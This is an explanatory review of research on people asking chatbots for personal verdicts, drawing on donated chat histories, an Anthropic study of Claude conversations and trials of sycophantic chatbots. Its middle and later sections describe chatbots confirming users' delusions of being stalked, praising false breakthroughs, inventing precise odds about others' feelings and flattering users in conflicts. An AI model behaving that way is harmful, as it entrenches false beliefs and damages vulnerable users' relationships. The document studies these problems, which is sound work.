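People with a personal problem often ask a chatbot for a verdict instead of help reaching their own. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Myra Cheng of Stanford, Lujain Ibrahim of Oxford and their colleagues call this oracle use. They looked for it in nearly 210,000 real messages. Among people who donated their chat histories, a growing share of personal questions took this form, and few donors knew which kind of request they made most often. The study did not record whether people believed the answers, so it can't show over-trust on its own.

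### Four oracle roles and their alternatives

Oracle use means asking a chatbot to supply an interpretation, judgment, decision or personal message. For each, the researchers also defined an alternative in which the chatbot provides material and the user does the judging. The example prompts in the table come from their study.

| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
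| Judging | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

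The study counts requests for predictions under the evaluator role. Nadia is using a chatbot as an evaluator both when she asks whether leaving would be selfish and when she asks whether her company will cut her job, though only the second question will be settled by later events. Because the study counts both kinds of question together, it can't show how often people ask chatbots about the future.

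The ghost-writer role is the most debatable of the four. A chatbot that writes Nadia's resignation letter may determine how she explains herself to people she has worked with for years. Writing a text to say she can't make it to dinner involves very little judgment, but it also counts as oracle use. When the researchers repeated their main analyses without the two writing roles, some of the trends changed a lot.

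They left out factual questions, creative writing and translation. They also left out messages in which people only described their feelings, because a message like "I am feeling sad" doesn't make clear what sort of reply the person wants.

### How a model labelled the messages

The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro definitions and examples of the eight roles, and it assigned each message to one of them or to "not applicable". To check its work, two people independently labelled 219 of the messages, a sample that deliberately over-represented the rarer roles. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

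κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than chance, and 1 when they always agree. Gemini's kappa was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.71 with the other, and the two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.67. So Gemini agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since one message can ask both whether Nadia was rude and how to reply.

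Gemini identified some roles much more accurately than others. Of the 30 messages in the sample that it labelled as evaluator requests, each annotator agreed on 27. Of the 30 it labelled as interpreter requests, one annotator agreed on 9 and the other on 14. The topic of the messages seems to have caused the errors. For example, Gemini labelled a question about whether a relationship would get better as an interpreter request, but both annotators labelled it as an evaluator request. Mistakes like this don't affect the total for oracle roles, because both roles are oracle roles. Of the 120 messages that Gemini assigned to any oracle role, each annotator agreed that 94 belonged in one.

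### Where the messages came from

About 68,000 of the messages were already public. Most came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models from February 2023 to May 2024. The researchers kept its English prompts that had some personal element. The rest came from *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset in which 1,058 people did two tasks of their own choosing with a chatbot, with up to ten minutes for each. These people knew that researchers would see their conversations, so they probably avoided some questions.

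To better capture how people use chatbots in private, Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues built a website where people could upload their whole ChatGPT or Claude history. The researchers received only the labels, not the conversations. Fifty-two people in the United States donated data on 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. About 22% of these messages were personal questions that fitted one of the eight roles.

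In both public datasets, more than 90% of the requests to understand or judge something were oracle requests. People almost never asked for several interpretations of a text message. But when they were choosing what to do, they asked for options slightly more often than for a decision. The 90% figure may reflect ordinary speech more than anything specific to AI, since people also ask their friends "Is she upset with me?" and seldom ask them for a list of possible readings.

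### Is oracle use increasing?

The best evidence of a rise comes from the donors, because the researchers could follow the same people over time. They fitted a model of the form

log(odds) = αᵢ + βt

The odds here compare oracle requests with requests for the alternatives. Time in years is t, and αᵢ gives each donor i a separate starting level, so β measures only changes within individual donors. This matters because the earliest three months of data contain 82 messages from three people, while the latest three contain 23,714 from all 52.

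The odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose by a factor of 1.40 a year. If oracle requests made up half of a donor's personal questions at the start, they would make up about 58% after one year and 66% after two.

As a share of *all* donors' messages, however, oracle requests stayed roughly flat (the odds rose by a factor of 1.09 a year, p = 0.24). Both results can be true. If 10 of every 100 messages are oracle requests, and requests for the alternatives fall from 10 to 5, the odds of an oracle request relative to the alternatives double, even though people make oracle requests as often as before.

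The flat total also combines opposite trends. Donors asked AI to write for them less often over time, but with writing and editing messages excluded, the odds that a message was an oracle request rose by a factor of 1.30 a year (p < 0.001). The clearest growth was in evaluator requests, which include Nadia's questions about selfishness and her company's plans. Between September 2024 and August 2026, their odds rose by a factor of 1.81 a year in messages about work and learning, and doubled each year in messages about relationships. Gemini also labelled the evaluator role very reliably. Requests for decisions did not change significantly within donors in either area.

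WildChat showed no significant overall rise. Interpreter and evaluator requests grew as a share of personal questions (p = 0.04 for each), and the overall rise was also significant when the writing roles were excluded (p = 0.006). But WildChat covers less than a year and a half, and any trend in it could reflect a change in who was using the service.

The donors are a small and unusual group. Of 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 of those completed the study. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and have had more than 50 conversations with AI. Anyone who had tried asking chatbots for verdicts in 2023 and then lost interest probably wouldn't have qualified, so the selection criteria may explain some of the rise. The chatbots also changed a great deal over these years, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully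 separate changes in users from changes in models.

For the same reason, the 22% figure is weak evidence about chatbot users in general. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. It used a narrower definition, which covered only people who asked what they themselves should do.

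### Differences by age and sex

In the ThoughtTrace data, people aged 34 or under made oracle requests at a significantly higher rate than older people, and men did so at a higher rate than women. Both differences remained when the researchers accounted for education, topic and how often people used AI. But they seem to be small, each about a fifth of a standard deviation by a rough calculation from the test results. Among the 52 donors, younger people also tended to make more oracle requests, but this could be chance (p = 0.061).

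The age difference fits the surveys, in which younger people generally trusted AI more. The sex difference is harder to reconcile with the Japanese survey, where teenage girls and young women were the group most likely to trust AI's relationship advice. But trusting advice is different from asking for a verdict, and Jin and colleagues studied adults, many of them graduates, who were doing tasks for a research project.

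### What donors thought they were doing

Before seeing any results, donors reported which of the eight roles they had used AI for and ranked those roles by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing.

Most of the errors in donors' reports made them look more independent than their records did. Asking AI to make a decision ranked first in the records but fourth in their reports. Using AI as a deliberator ranked second to last in the records but second in their reports.

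Part of this gap may come from the survey's wording, which described the deliberator role as helping to "get more information to make a judgment". Someone who looks up notice periods before deciding whether to resign could honestly say she uses AI that way, but Gemini would label her question factual and leave it out. The survey also covered only the past six months, while the donated histories could go back years.

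Still, people misjudge their use of AI in other settings too. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), by Sunny Yu, Myra Cheng and colleagues, compared how often people said they would use AI for simple tasks (33%) with how often people actually did (47%).

The website then showed donors charts of their own use, with examples from their conversations. In written comments, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One had not expected to be asking AI what to think or do "66% of the time!" Another had noticed doing so mainly under stress or before big decisions. When the researchers asked donors to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI in this way, and seven wanted to use AI more.

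The charts may have encouraged that answer, because their label for oracle use, "Tell me what to think or do", sounds worse than the alternative, "Help me work it out myself". Of the 52 donors, 51 also accepted the analysis as accurate, even though the human annotators had rejected about a fifth of Gemini's oracle labels. The donors had largely trusted an AI's description of their own behaviour. The study ended there, so nobody knows whether the 19 cut back.

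### Do people ask a human the same way?

Oracle use may have little to do with AI if people also ask their friends for verdicts. The researchers tested this in the experiment with 520 people. Each participant picked a dilemma, such as whether to take a job offer or contact someone they had lost touch with, and discussed it for six to eight turns with a partner labelled as either AI or another participant.

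| | Partner labelled AI | Partner labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle requests as a share of messages | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Participants who made at least one | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| Participants who made two or more | 38.3% | 20.5% |

Even with a supposed stranger, half of the participants asked for a verdict at least once. They asked for verdicts more often when their partner was labelled AI, mainly because they more often asked it to make the decision.

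The difference may come from how the partners replied rather than how they were labeled. Both groups talked to the same three language models, but in the "human" group the researchers instructed the model to play a research participant and added delays to make its replies believable. A model playing a person may talk about its own experience or offer less advice, and people may then ask it for less. To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers would need to give both groups the same kind of replies. Disbelief does not explain the result, since the difference remained when they excluded the 68 people who had found their human partner unconvincing.

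Despite the extra requests, participants rated the two kinds of partner about equally trustworthy and changed their minds about the dilemma by about the same amount with each (p = 0.80). People who made at least one oracle request shifted more than those who made none, but the requests may not have caused the difference. Someone who is still undecided has more reason to ask for a verdict and is also easier to persuade.

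Participants in the AI group had also described AI with a metaphor before the conversation, and those who used warmer metaphors were more likely to make an oracle request. This is a correlation, but it suggests that seeing AI as a cold, neutral machine isn't the only reason people ask it for verdicts. People may also find it easier to ask when nobody is there to judge them. More than half of the donors in the other study gave that as a reason for taking personal questions to AI.

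### Chatbots that take sides

Random assignment gives firmer evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects how people ask. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss personal topics with a chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers set up one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to agree with users, one to challenge them and one to stay neutral. They chose topics involving something unwise that the user was considering or had already done, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

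*LLMs as Oracles* reanalysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 of these people. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% of messages to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% for the neutral one (p < 0.001). The average participant sent about 94 messages, so the difference is roughly one extra oracle request per person in three weeks.

The challenging chatbot's result is surprising, because it should have put people off if they asked for verdicts to hear that they were right. But both biased chatbots also gave more oracular responses than the neutral one, and a chatbot that gives an opinion may invite people to ask for another, whichever side it takes. Nadia might ask a flattering chatbot what her boss's silence means because it seems to understand her. She might ask a critical one whether she is really being selfish because it has just implied that she is. Because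 replies might encourage oracle use, the researchers tried making them less oracular.

It is less clear that the effect builds up. The trends in oracle use over the three weeks did not differ significantly between the three chatbots (p = 0.990). Use rose significantly with the sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.03) but not with the neutral one (p = 0.19). That rise could reflect growing dependence, but people may just have asked more freely as they got used to the sessions.

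### Why asking is not yet over-trust

Someone can ask for a verdict without intending to accept it. Nadia may type "Is it selfish to leave now?" because it is shorter than asking for the main considerations on each side, or because she just wants something to argue with. Donors' most common reasons for taking personal questions to AI were that it was available when they needed it (81%) and that it was faster or easier than asking a person (65%). People can have either reason without believing that the AI's answers are true.

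Someone can also make a request that the study would count as good and then trust the reply far too much. Suppose Nadia asks for common reasons why a boss might stop talking to someone, which makes the chatbot a contextualizer. The first reason on the list is a planned dismissal, so she starts clearing her desk.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe what would have to follow a request before a person has handed the forming of a belief over to AI. They set three conditions:

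- The person comes to hold the belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote.
- She then reasons from it or acts on it.
- It continues to guide her later, in other situations.

If a chatbot tells Nadia that leaving is selfish, she might agree, turn down another job because of it, and still think of herself as disloyal a year later. A log of her messages would contain only her question. Even if she did all this, whether she had trusted the chatbot too much would depend on how good its grounds were.

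Collecting more chat records can't fill this gap. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked. *LLMs as Oracles* suggests asking people to label a sample of their own messages with what they wanted and what happened afterwards.

Researchers may be able to run a partial test with existing data. ThoughtTrace participants recorded 10,174 private thoughts during their conversations, including reactions to replies they had just read. Researchers could find the participants who asked whether they were being unreasonable, then count how many wrote that the answer settled the matter and how many wrote that they didn't believe it.

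## An analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined users' messages and Claude's replies in about 1.5 million chats. Claude is made by the American company Anthropic, where both lead authors worked. It rarely did anything as serious as confirming a delusion, but milder distortion was fairly common in chats about relationships. Users rated the affected chats more favourably than average.

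### Beliefs, values and actions

The study covers three risks: distorted beliefs about the world, delegated value judgments and delegated actions. If Nadia asks whether her boss wants her gone and Claude answers that he definitely does, she risks forming a distorted belief about a matter of fact. If she asks whether leaving would be wrong and accepts Claude's verdict, she has delegated a value judgment. If Claude writes her resignation letter and she sends it unchanged, she has delegated an action.

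Claude's agreement with a moral judgment the user has already made doesn't count under the value category, but a verdict of its own does. The action category covers only tasks that involve personal or moral values. If a student has Claude write a science paper, the rating is "none", but if the paper is for an ethics class, the rating is "mild". The researchers were interested in whether people's actions express their values, not in cheating.

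Each chat gets a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each risk. For the risk to beliefs, the rating is "none" if Claude tells someone with headaches that a brain tumour is an unlikely cause and recommends a doctor, and "mild" if Claude lets a few doubtful claims pass. It is "moderate" if Claude tells a user that clicks from a smart TV could well mean a neighbour is spying, and "severe" if Claude endorses a whole conspiracy theory over dozens of messages. High stakes and confident wording raise the rating, and it is usually lower if the user argues back.

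These ratings measure a chat's potential to lead someone astray. The researchers looked separately for signs in the chat that it had. A case involving beliefs counted only if the user made clear that they now held a false or unfounded belief more firmly, or had acted on it. For actions, the user had to report doing something because of Claude and then regret it or recognise that it did not reflect their own judgment. For values, the user had to adopt a moral view from Claude and later disown it.

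### How the researchers studied chats without reading them

The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying chats without showing them to staff. They started with 1,499,397 randomly selected chats from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as requests to fix computer code, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining chats and described what Claude and the user had done.

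Next, software turned each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar descriptions together. A model wrote a summary of each group, and the researchers worked from these summaries and the counts. The words attributed to users and Claude below come from the summaries, so they illustrate the kind of thing each wrote and are not exact quotations.

### How often it happened

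The table combines figures from the paper with rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study, converted to chats per 100,000.

| Risk | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | about 410 | 76 | 48 |
| Delegated value judgments | about 480 | about 48 | none found |
| Delegated actions | about 880 | about 17 | 18 |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs therefore appeared in 0.076% of chats, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million chats a day, which is the researchers' assumption and not Claude's actual traffic, that would be

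100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 chats a day

This is a count of chats, and one person could account for several. It also assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users.

Signs of an actual distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of chats, or roughly 720. Opus looked for these signs in chats with either moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. There were about 7,200 such chats, and about one in ten showed them. For actions the ratio was about one in 50, partly because only regretted actions counted.

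The rates varied widely by topic. Software development came up in about 40% of chats and carried almost no risk. In chats about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three risks, though a chart in Anthropic's summary puts the figure nearer 9.5%. Adding up the rates for the three risks gives at most 1.9% for all chats, so relationship and lifestyle chats were at least four times as likely as the average chat to have that potential.

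A later Anthropic study, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, found a similar pattern using a different measure. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of personal guidance chats overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Agreement and false precision

Claude most often risked distorting a user's belief by agreeing with it. In one group of chats, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were stalking them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as evidence, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, users thought they had made a scientific breakthrough, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved problem in mathematics, and Claude called their work genius.

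The next most common mechanism was false precision about things that nobody could know. One example in the rating instructions is a prediction that a man "will break within 7–10 days". A large share of these cases were about what someone else thought or felt. Users described a glance, an emoji or how long a person took to answer a text, and Claude told them it was a sign of love. It also gave percentages for how things would turn out and wrote out the other person's supposed thoughts.

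A precise number is justified if good evidence supports it. If Nadia asks about her job, giving her the 10% base rate is more honest than telling her "you'll be fine". The rating instructions list specific percentages on uncertain matters as a warning sign, so Opus may have flagged some reasonable forecasts. But Claude has no grounds for claiming an "80% chance" that a man is in love based on his choice of emoji, even if he later turns out to be.

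Divination and confident diagnoses of people Claude had never met, such as "he is clearly a narcissist", were less common. In one group of chats, Claude treated tarot cards as a source of facts about what others felt and would do, and gave instructions such as "call tomorrow". Outright fabrication was rare. A user who checked Claude's replies only for invented facts would therefore miss most of these problems, because claims about a particular person's feelings can't be looked up in a reference work.

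The ranking of mechanisms is rough because a model based it on 132 group summaries, not the 7,200 individual chats, and a summary that mentioned two mechanisms counted towards both.

These potential distortions were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings. Future outcomes, facts about the world and users' ideas about themselves were also common subjects.

### How a belief can grow during a chat

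In most of the chats with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the problem got worse as the chat went on. Users asked for confirmation, got it and built further claims on it. Some asked "am I crazy?" and took Claude's agreement with their belief as proof, though the question sounds like an attempt to test it.

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 20% chance that her colleagues are conspiring against her. She asks Claude, and it agrees. If she thinks Claude is twice as likely to agree when there is a conspiracy as when there isn't, her odds should double, from 1:4 to 1:2. If she asks three more times, gets the same answer, and treats each one as new evidence, her odds reach 4:1, or 80%. But if Claude would have agreed either way, its answers aren't evidence of a conspiracy, and she should still be at 20%. Even if the source were unbiased, the same answer repeated four times would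 not be four independent pieces of evidence.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled the chats of 19 people who had gone through relatively severe delusional episodes, and found evidence that the users and the chatbots had amplified each other's false beliefs. Allan Brooks's long exchange with a chatbot that confirmed his false discovery is a well-known example of such a spiral. The 19 people had given their transcripts to a study of chatbot harms, so their chats can help explain how a spiral works but not how common spirals are.

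Chats about values and actions more often stayed at the same level. People repeatedly asked Claude to judge the same partner or boss, or came back for the next message to send. Claude called partners "toxic", divided blame by percentage and told users to block people. In some workplace chats, users resigned or cut off contact with colleagues after Claude took their side.

It is hard to say how many of these verdicts were bad. Some partners are abusive, and a user in danger may need to hear that plainly more than a question about her values. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come first in a crisis, but their ratings mostly concern how Claude reached its verdict and how much the user deferred to it. Claude had heard from only one person, so the transcript alone often cannot show whether the verdict was fair.

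### Putting Claude's judgment above one's own

Some users wrote that Claude's judgment was better than theirs, which the researchers call authority projection. The user has to say so explicitly, for example by writing "You know better than me". Asking "What do you think?" 20 times or following every suggestion does not meet the definition on its own.

In the mildest cases, users deferred to Claude on one subject, such as nutrition. In severe cases, they treated it as a master, parent or god, and some asked its permission to sleep. Users most commonly treated Claude as an expert or mentor, consulting it about their careers and relationships.

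Severe authority projection appeared in about one chat in 3,900, and some of those chats probably did not involve real deference. The researchers found that some were role-play and some contained computer code with comments like "Problem solved, my master". In others, the user was giving the orders, so those chats should not have been counted.

Even so, the low count suggests that people can accept a chatbot's claim, such as one about a boyfriend's feelings, without regarding it as an oracle. Only about 540 chats had moderate or severe authority projection, compared with about 7,200 that had moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. Even if all 540 were among the 7,200, more than nine in ten of those 7,200 contained no strong statement that Claude knew best.

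Among chats with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when authority projection, emotional attachment, dependence on Claude or personal vulnerability was greater. The links with authority projection and emotional attachment were the strongest. These links do not prove that deference causes harm. Opus rated both authority projection and actual harm from the same text, and a sentence such as "You were right, I should always listen to you" could have raised both ratings.

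### Regret and continued belief

The summaries of actual harm describe people who sent messages written by Claude, or with its help, to partners, relatives and people they were dating. Many regretted it immediately. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", and reported arguments, rejection or being blocked.

People who had adopted false or unfounded beliefs mostly kept them. Some thought the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and some lost money or ran into legal trouble.

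Much of the contrast between harmful actions and false beliefs comes from how they were defined. A harmful action was counted only if there was regret or something close to it, while a false belief was counted with or without regret. Someone who sent Claude's break-up message and stayed pleased with it would not appear in the figures, however unwise the break-up was. People probably also notice bad advice more easily than false beliefs, since a hostile reply to a message arrives quickly, while nothing may ever disprove a theory about secret surveillance.

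The researchers found no case in which someone adopted a moral view from Claude and then disowned it. But if Claude had changed a person's mind about her marriage, they could have found her case only if she realised this and came back to the same chat to say so. The absence of such cases is therefore very weak evidence that Claude never changed anyone's values.

### Why users approved of these chats

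Claude users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers analysed 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For all three risks, chats with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of positive ratings than this average.

The pattern held across topics, so it can't be explained simply by people rating personal chats higher than coding help. But it does not show that people liked the distortion itself. A user may have been grateful for a patient reply and barely noticed an overconfident sentence in it. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated an equally kind but more careful reply.

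Approval was still above average in chats that showed signs that someone had adopted a false belief. It was well below average after regretted actions, as expected, because regret was part of the definition. The paper also reports low approval after distorted value judgments had actually occurred, but this result is hard to interpret because the researchers could not find any genuine examples to check the label against.

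High approval matters because developers can train chatbots on it, which encourages sycophancy. They often do this with a preference model, which learns from people's choices to predict which replies they will like. If people approve of being told their suspicions are right, the model will tend to score those replies highly and the chatbot will give more of them. A thumbs up also comes too early to reflect the outcome. Nadia may rate her resignation letter minutes after Claude writes it, before she knows whether she regrets sending it.

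Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would have this effect. They invented 360 conversations designed to elicit distorting replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which reply the preference model would choose from batches of different sizes. If 20% of the possible replies are distorting, a model that always preferred them would choose one from a batch of eight 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), while a model that always avoided them would almost never choose one. A model with no preference would choose one 20% of the time, whatever the size of the batch.

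Anthropic had trained the real preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to choose from larger batches barely changed the share of distorting replies. So this preference model would not have driven Claude towards distortion in the way that raw thumbs-up ratings might, but it would not have removed the problem either. The test is imperfect because the model used to rate the replies sometimes gave different ratings to replies with no apparent difference.

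### How reliable the labels are

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 chats on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

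A check on 50 chats is also too small to measure how often Opus made rare mistakes, and severe cases are so rare that even a few mistakes can distort the estimate. If Opus wrongly rated as severe one in 150 of the chats that passed the first filter, those errors would make up about 0.05% of all chats, which is most of the reported 0.076%. The paper's margins of error account for the random choice of chats but not for these mistakes.

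Some labels also seem too broad. People in one group labeled as having moderate potential for delegated actions had Claude write complete news articles for online platforms. They may have misled their readers, but there is little sign that they had given up their own judgment.

Other errors would make the reported rates too low. In a test, the first filter threw out about 12% of the chats with moderate or severe ratings. The researchers also looked at each chat separately, so they could not tell that a user had acted on Claude's advice unless she said so in that chat. If Nadia resigned because of Claude and never mentioned it there, the study would record at most a potential for harm.

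The results also apply only to one company's users and to the models in use in December 2025, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to discourage or moralise.

### An unexplained rise

In the rated chats, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before. But the rise continued over several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it.

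A change in what people rate could produce such a rise even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same. Suppose five of 100 rated chats are potentially harmful and 40 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model eliminates 30 of the complaints, the same five chats go from 5% of the total to about 7%. Personal topics became more common among the rated chats, but the rate of potential harm also rose within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole rise.

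Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Signs of vulnerability, such as a recent loss or a mental health crisis, rose especially fast, and people's lives probably did not get that much harder in a single year. Over the same period, the share of positive ratings rose from 76% to 84%, so the chats people rated, the people rating them or Claude itself must have changed in other ways too.

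## Trials of whether people follow a chatbot's personal advice

In a large British trial, three quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice. In other experiments, a flattering chatbot made people more certain they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. These results show that chatbots can influence people, but whether people trust them too much depends on how good the advice is, and few of these trials compared how people respond to good and bad advice.

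### Three quarters said they followed the advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 adults in the UK talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it, such as whether they felt insecure in their job. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, which had different instructions for each group. The ninth, a control group, talked with it about a hobby or interest.

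Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants reported back on what they had done. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The researchers had told everyone that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution.

The hobby group's figure suggests that much of the 75.6% has little to do with trusting AI on personal matters. People may follow a suggestion because it is easy, or say they did because they think the researchers hope so, and nobody checked whether they had. The chatbot also gave far more advice in the personal conversations, so people had more chances to follow some of it. If it makes five suggestions and a person has a 25% chance of acting on each, the chance that she acts on at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. She could then truthfully report that she followed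 its advice even if she ignored most of it.

### Serious problems and risky advice

Nadia has more reason to be careful with advice to resign than with advice to take a walk at lunchtime. Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people make this distinction by having a model rate the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and the rate stayed above 60% even in the higher categories. They were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems. Among those who rated their own problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

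The researchers' conclusion that users did not adjust their reliance to the stakes is stronger than their evidence supports. Their estimate suggested that people followed high-stakes advice less (−0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.01), so a modest drop remains plausible. Very little of the advice was drastic, and the researchers left the top category out of a chart because its seven people were too few for a reliable figure.

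Higher stakes also don't make advice less reliable. Nadia should check advice to resign more thoroughly than advice to take a walk, but if the advice to resign holds up, she has just as much reason to follow it. The trial did not record whether people checked the advice they received.

Most of the advice was probably harmless. Doctors, therapists, career coaches and other professionals had rated thousands of sample replies, and the researchers used these ratings to train a model that intercepted harmful messages before participants saw them. After reviewing the intercepted messages, the researchers judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen such a message.

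Harmless advice can still be useless. Even the professionals often disagreed about what was harmful. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject, where 0 means no better than chance. If experts can't agree on which career advice is bad, it is hard to say that someone was wrong to follow it.

The advice did not seem to make people any happier than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, allowing for how they had felt beforehand. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. It doesn't show that the advice hurt anyone, since talking about a difficult marriage for 20 minutes is likely to be less cheerful than talking about gardening. In both groups, people who followed the advice felt better later than those who didn't, but they may already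 have been ready to make changes. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether its advice was better than none.

### Flattering advice about conflicts

A chatbot can also change how people see a situation without telling them to do anything. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 language models sided with users. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

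Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared sycophantic replies, which endorsed what the person had done, with critical replies, which disapproved of it. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read one reply. In the other, they discussed one of their own real conflicts with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, after sycophantic replies than after critical ones.

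| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant steps such as apologising or changing one's behaviour. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the sycophantic one.

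In the live chat, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to come back to it with similar questions. They also had more trust in its competence and honesty.

People rated a reply higher and trusted it more when the researchers labelled it as human than when they labelled the same reply as AI. Yet the label made no significant difference to how far a sycophantic reply shifted people's view of the conflict. Under either label, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This fits the idea that agreement is more persuasive when it comes from an adviser who seems neutral, although the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it at random.

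These experiments had no neutral adviser, so part of each gap may come from the critical reply making people feel guilty rather than the sycophantic one making them feel righteous. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

It is also hard to say who was mistaken in the live chats. Forum members had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. However, the chatbot had heard only one side, and the same people would on average have reached a different view if the researchers had assigned them the other version, so at least one version must have misled some of them.

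### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of 1,364 participants included a neutral chatbot, a sycophantic one and a challenging one, as well as a control group that used no chatbot for the study. *LLMs as Oracles* later reanalysed the chats from this trial for oracle use.

After each session, participants reported how they felt and what they meant to do. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and had stronger intentions to act on the advice than those who used either of the other chatbots. In the British trial, intentions like these strongly predicted whether people later said they had followed the advice.

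Yet people who used the sycophantic chatbot were significantly more certain of their views only when compared with users of the challenging chatbot, not with users of the neutral one. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. These results suggest that criticism may account for a good part of the gaps in the table above. They are not conclusive, because blaming someone else and feeling in the right are different measures, and the neutral replies may also have been mildly reassuring.

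By the end of the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were a little less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. In the study's analysis, the shift towards AI advice was linked to feeling understood, not to greater certainty. If so, Nadia might come to rely on such a chatbot mainly because it is pleasant to talk to, without deciding that it is right.

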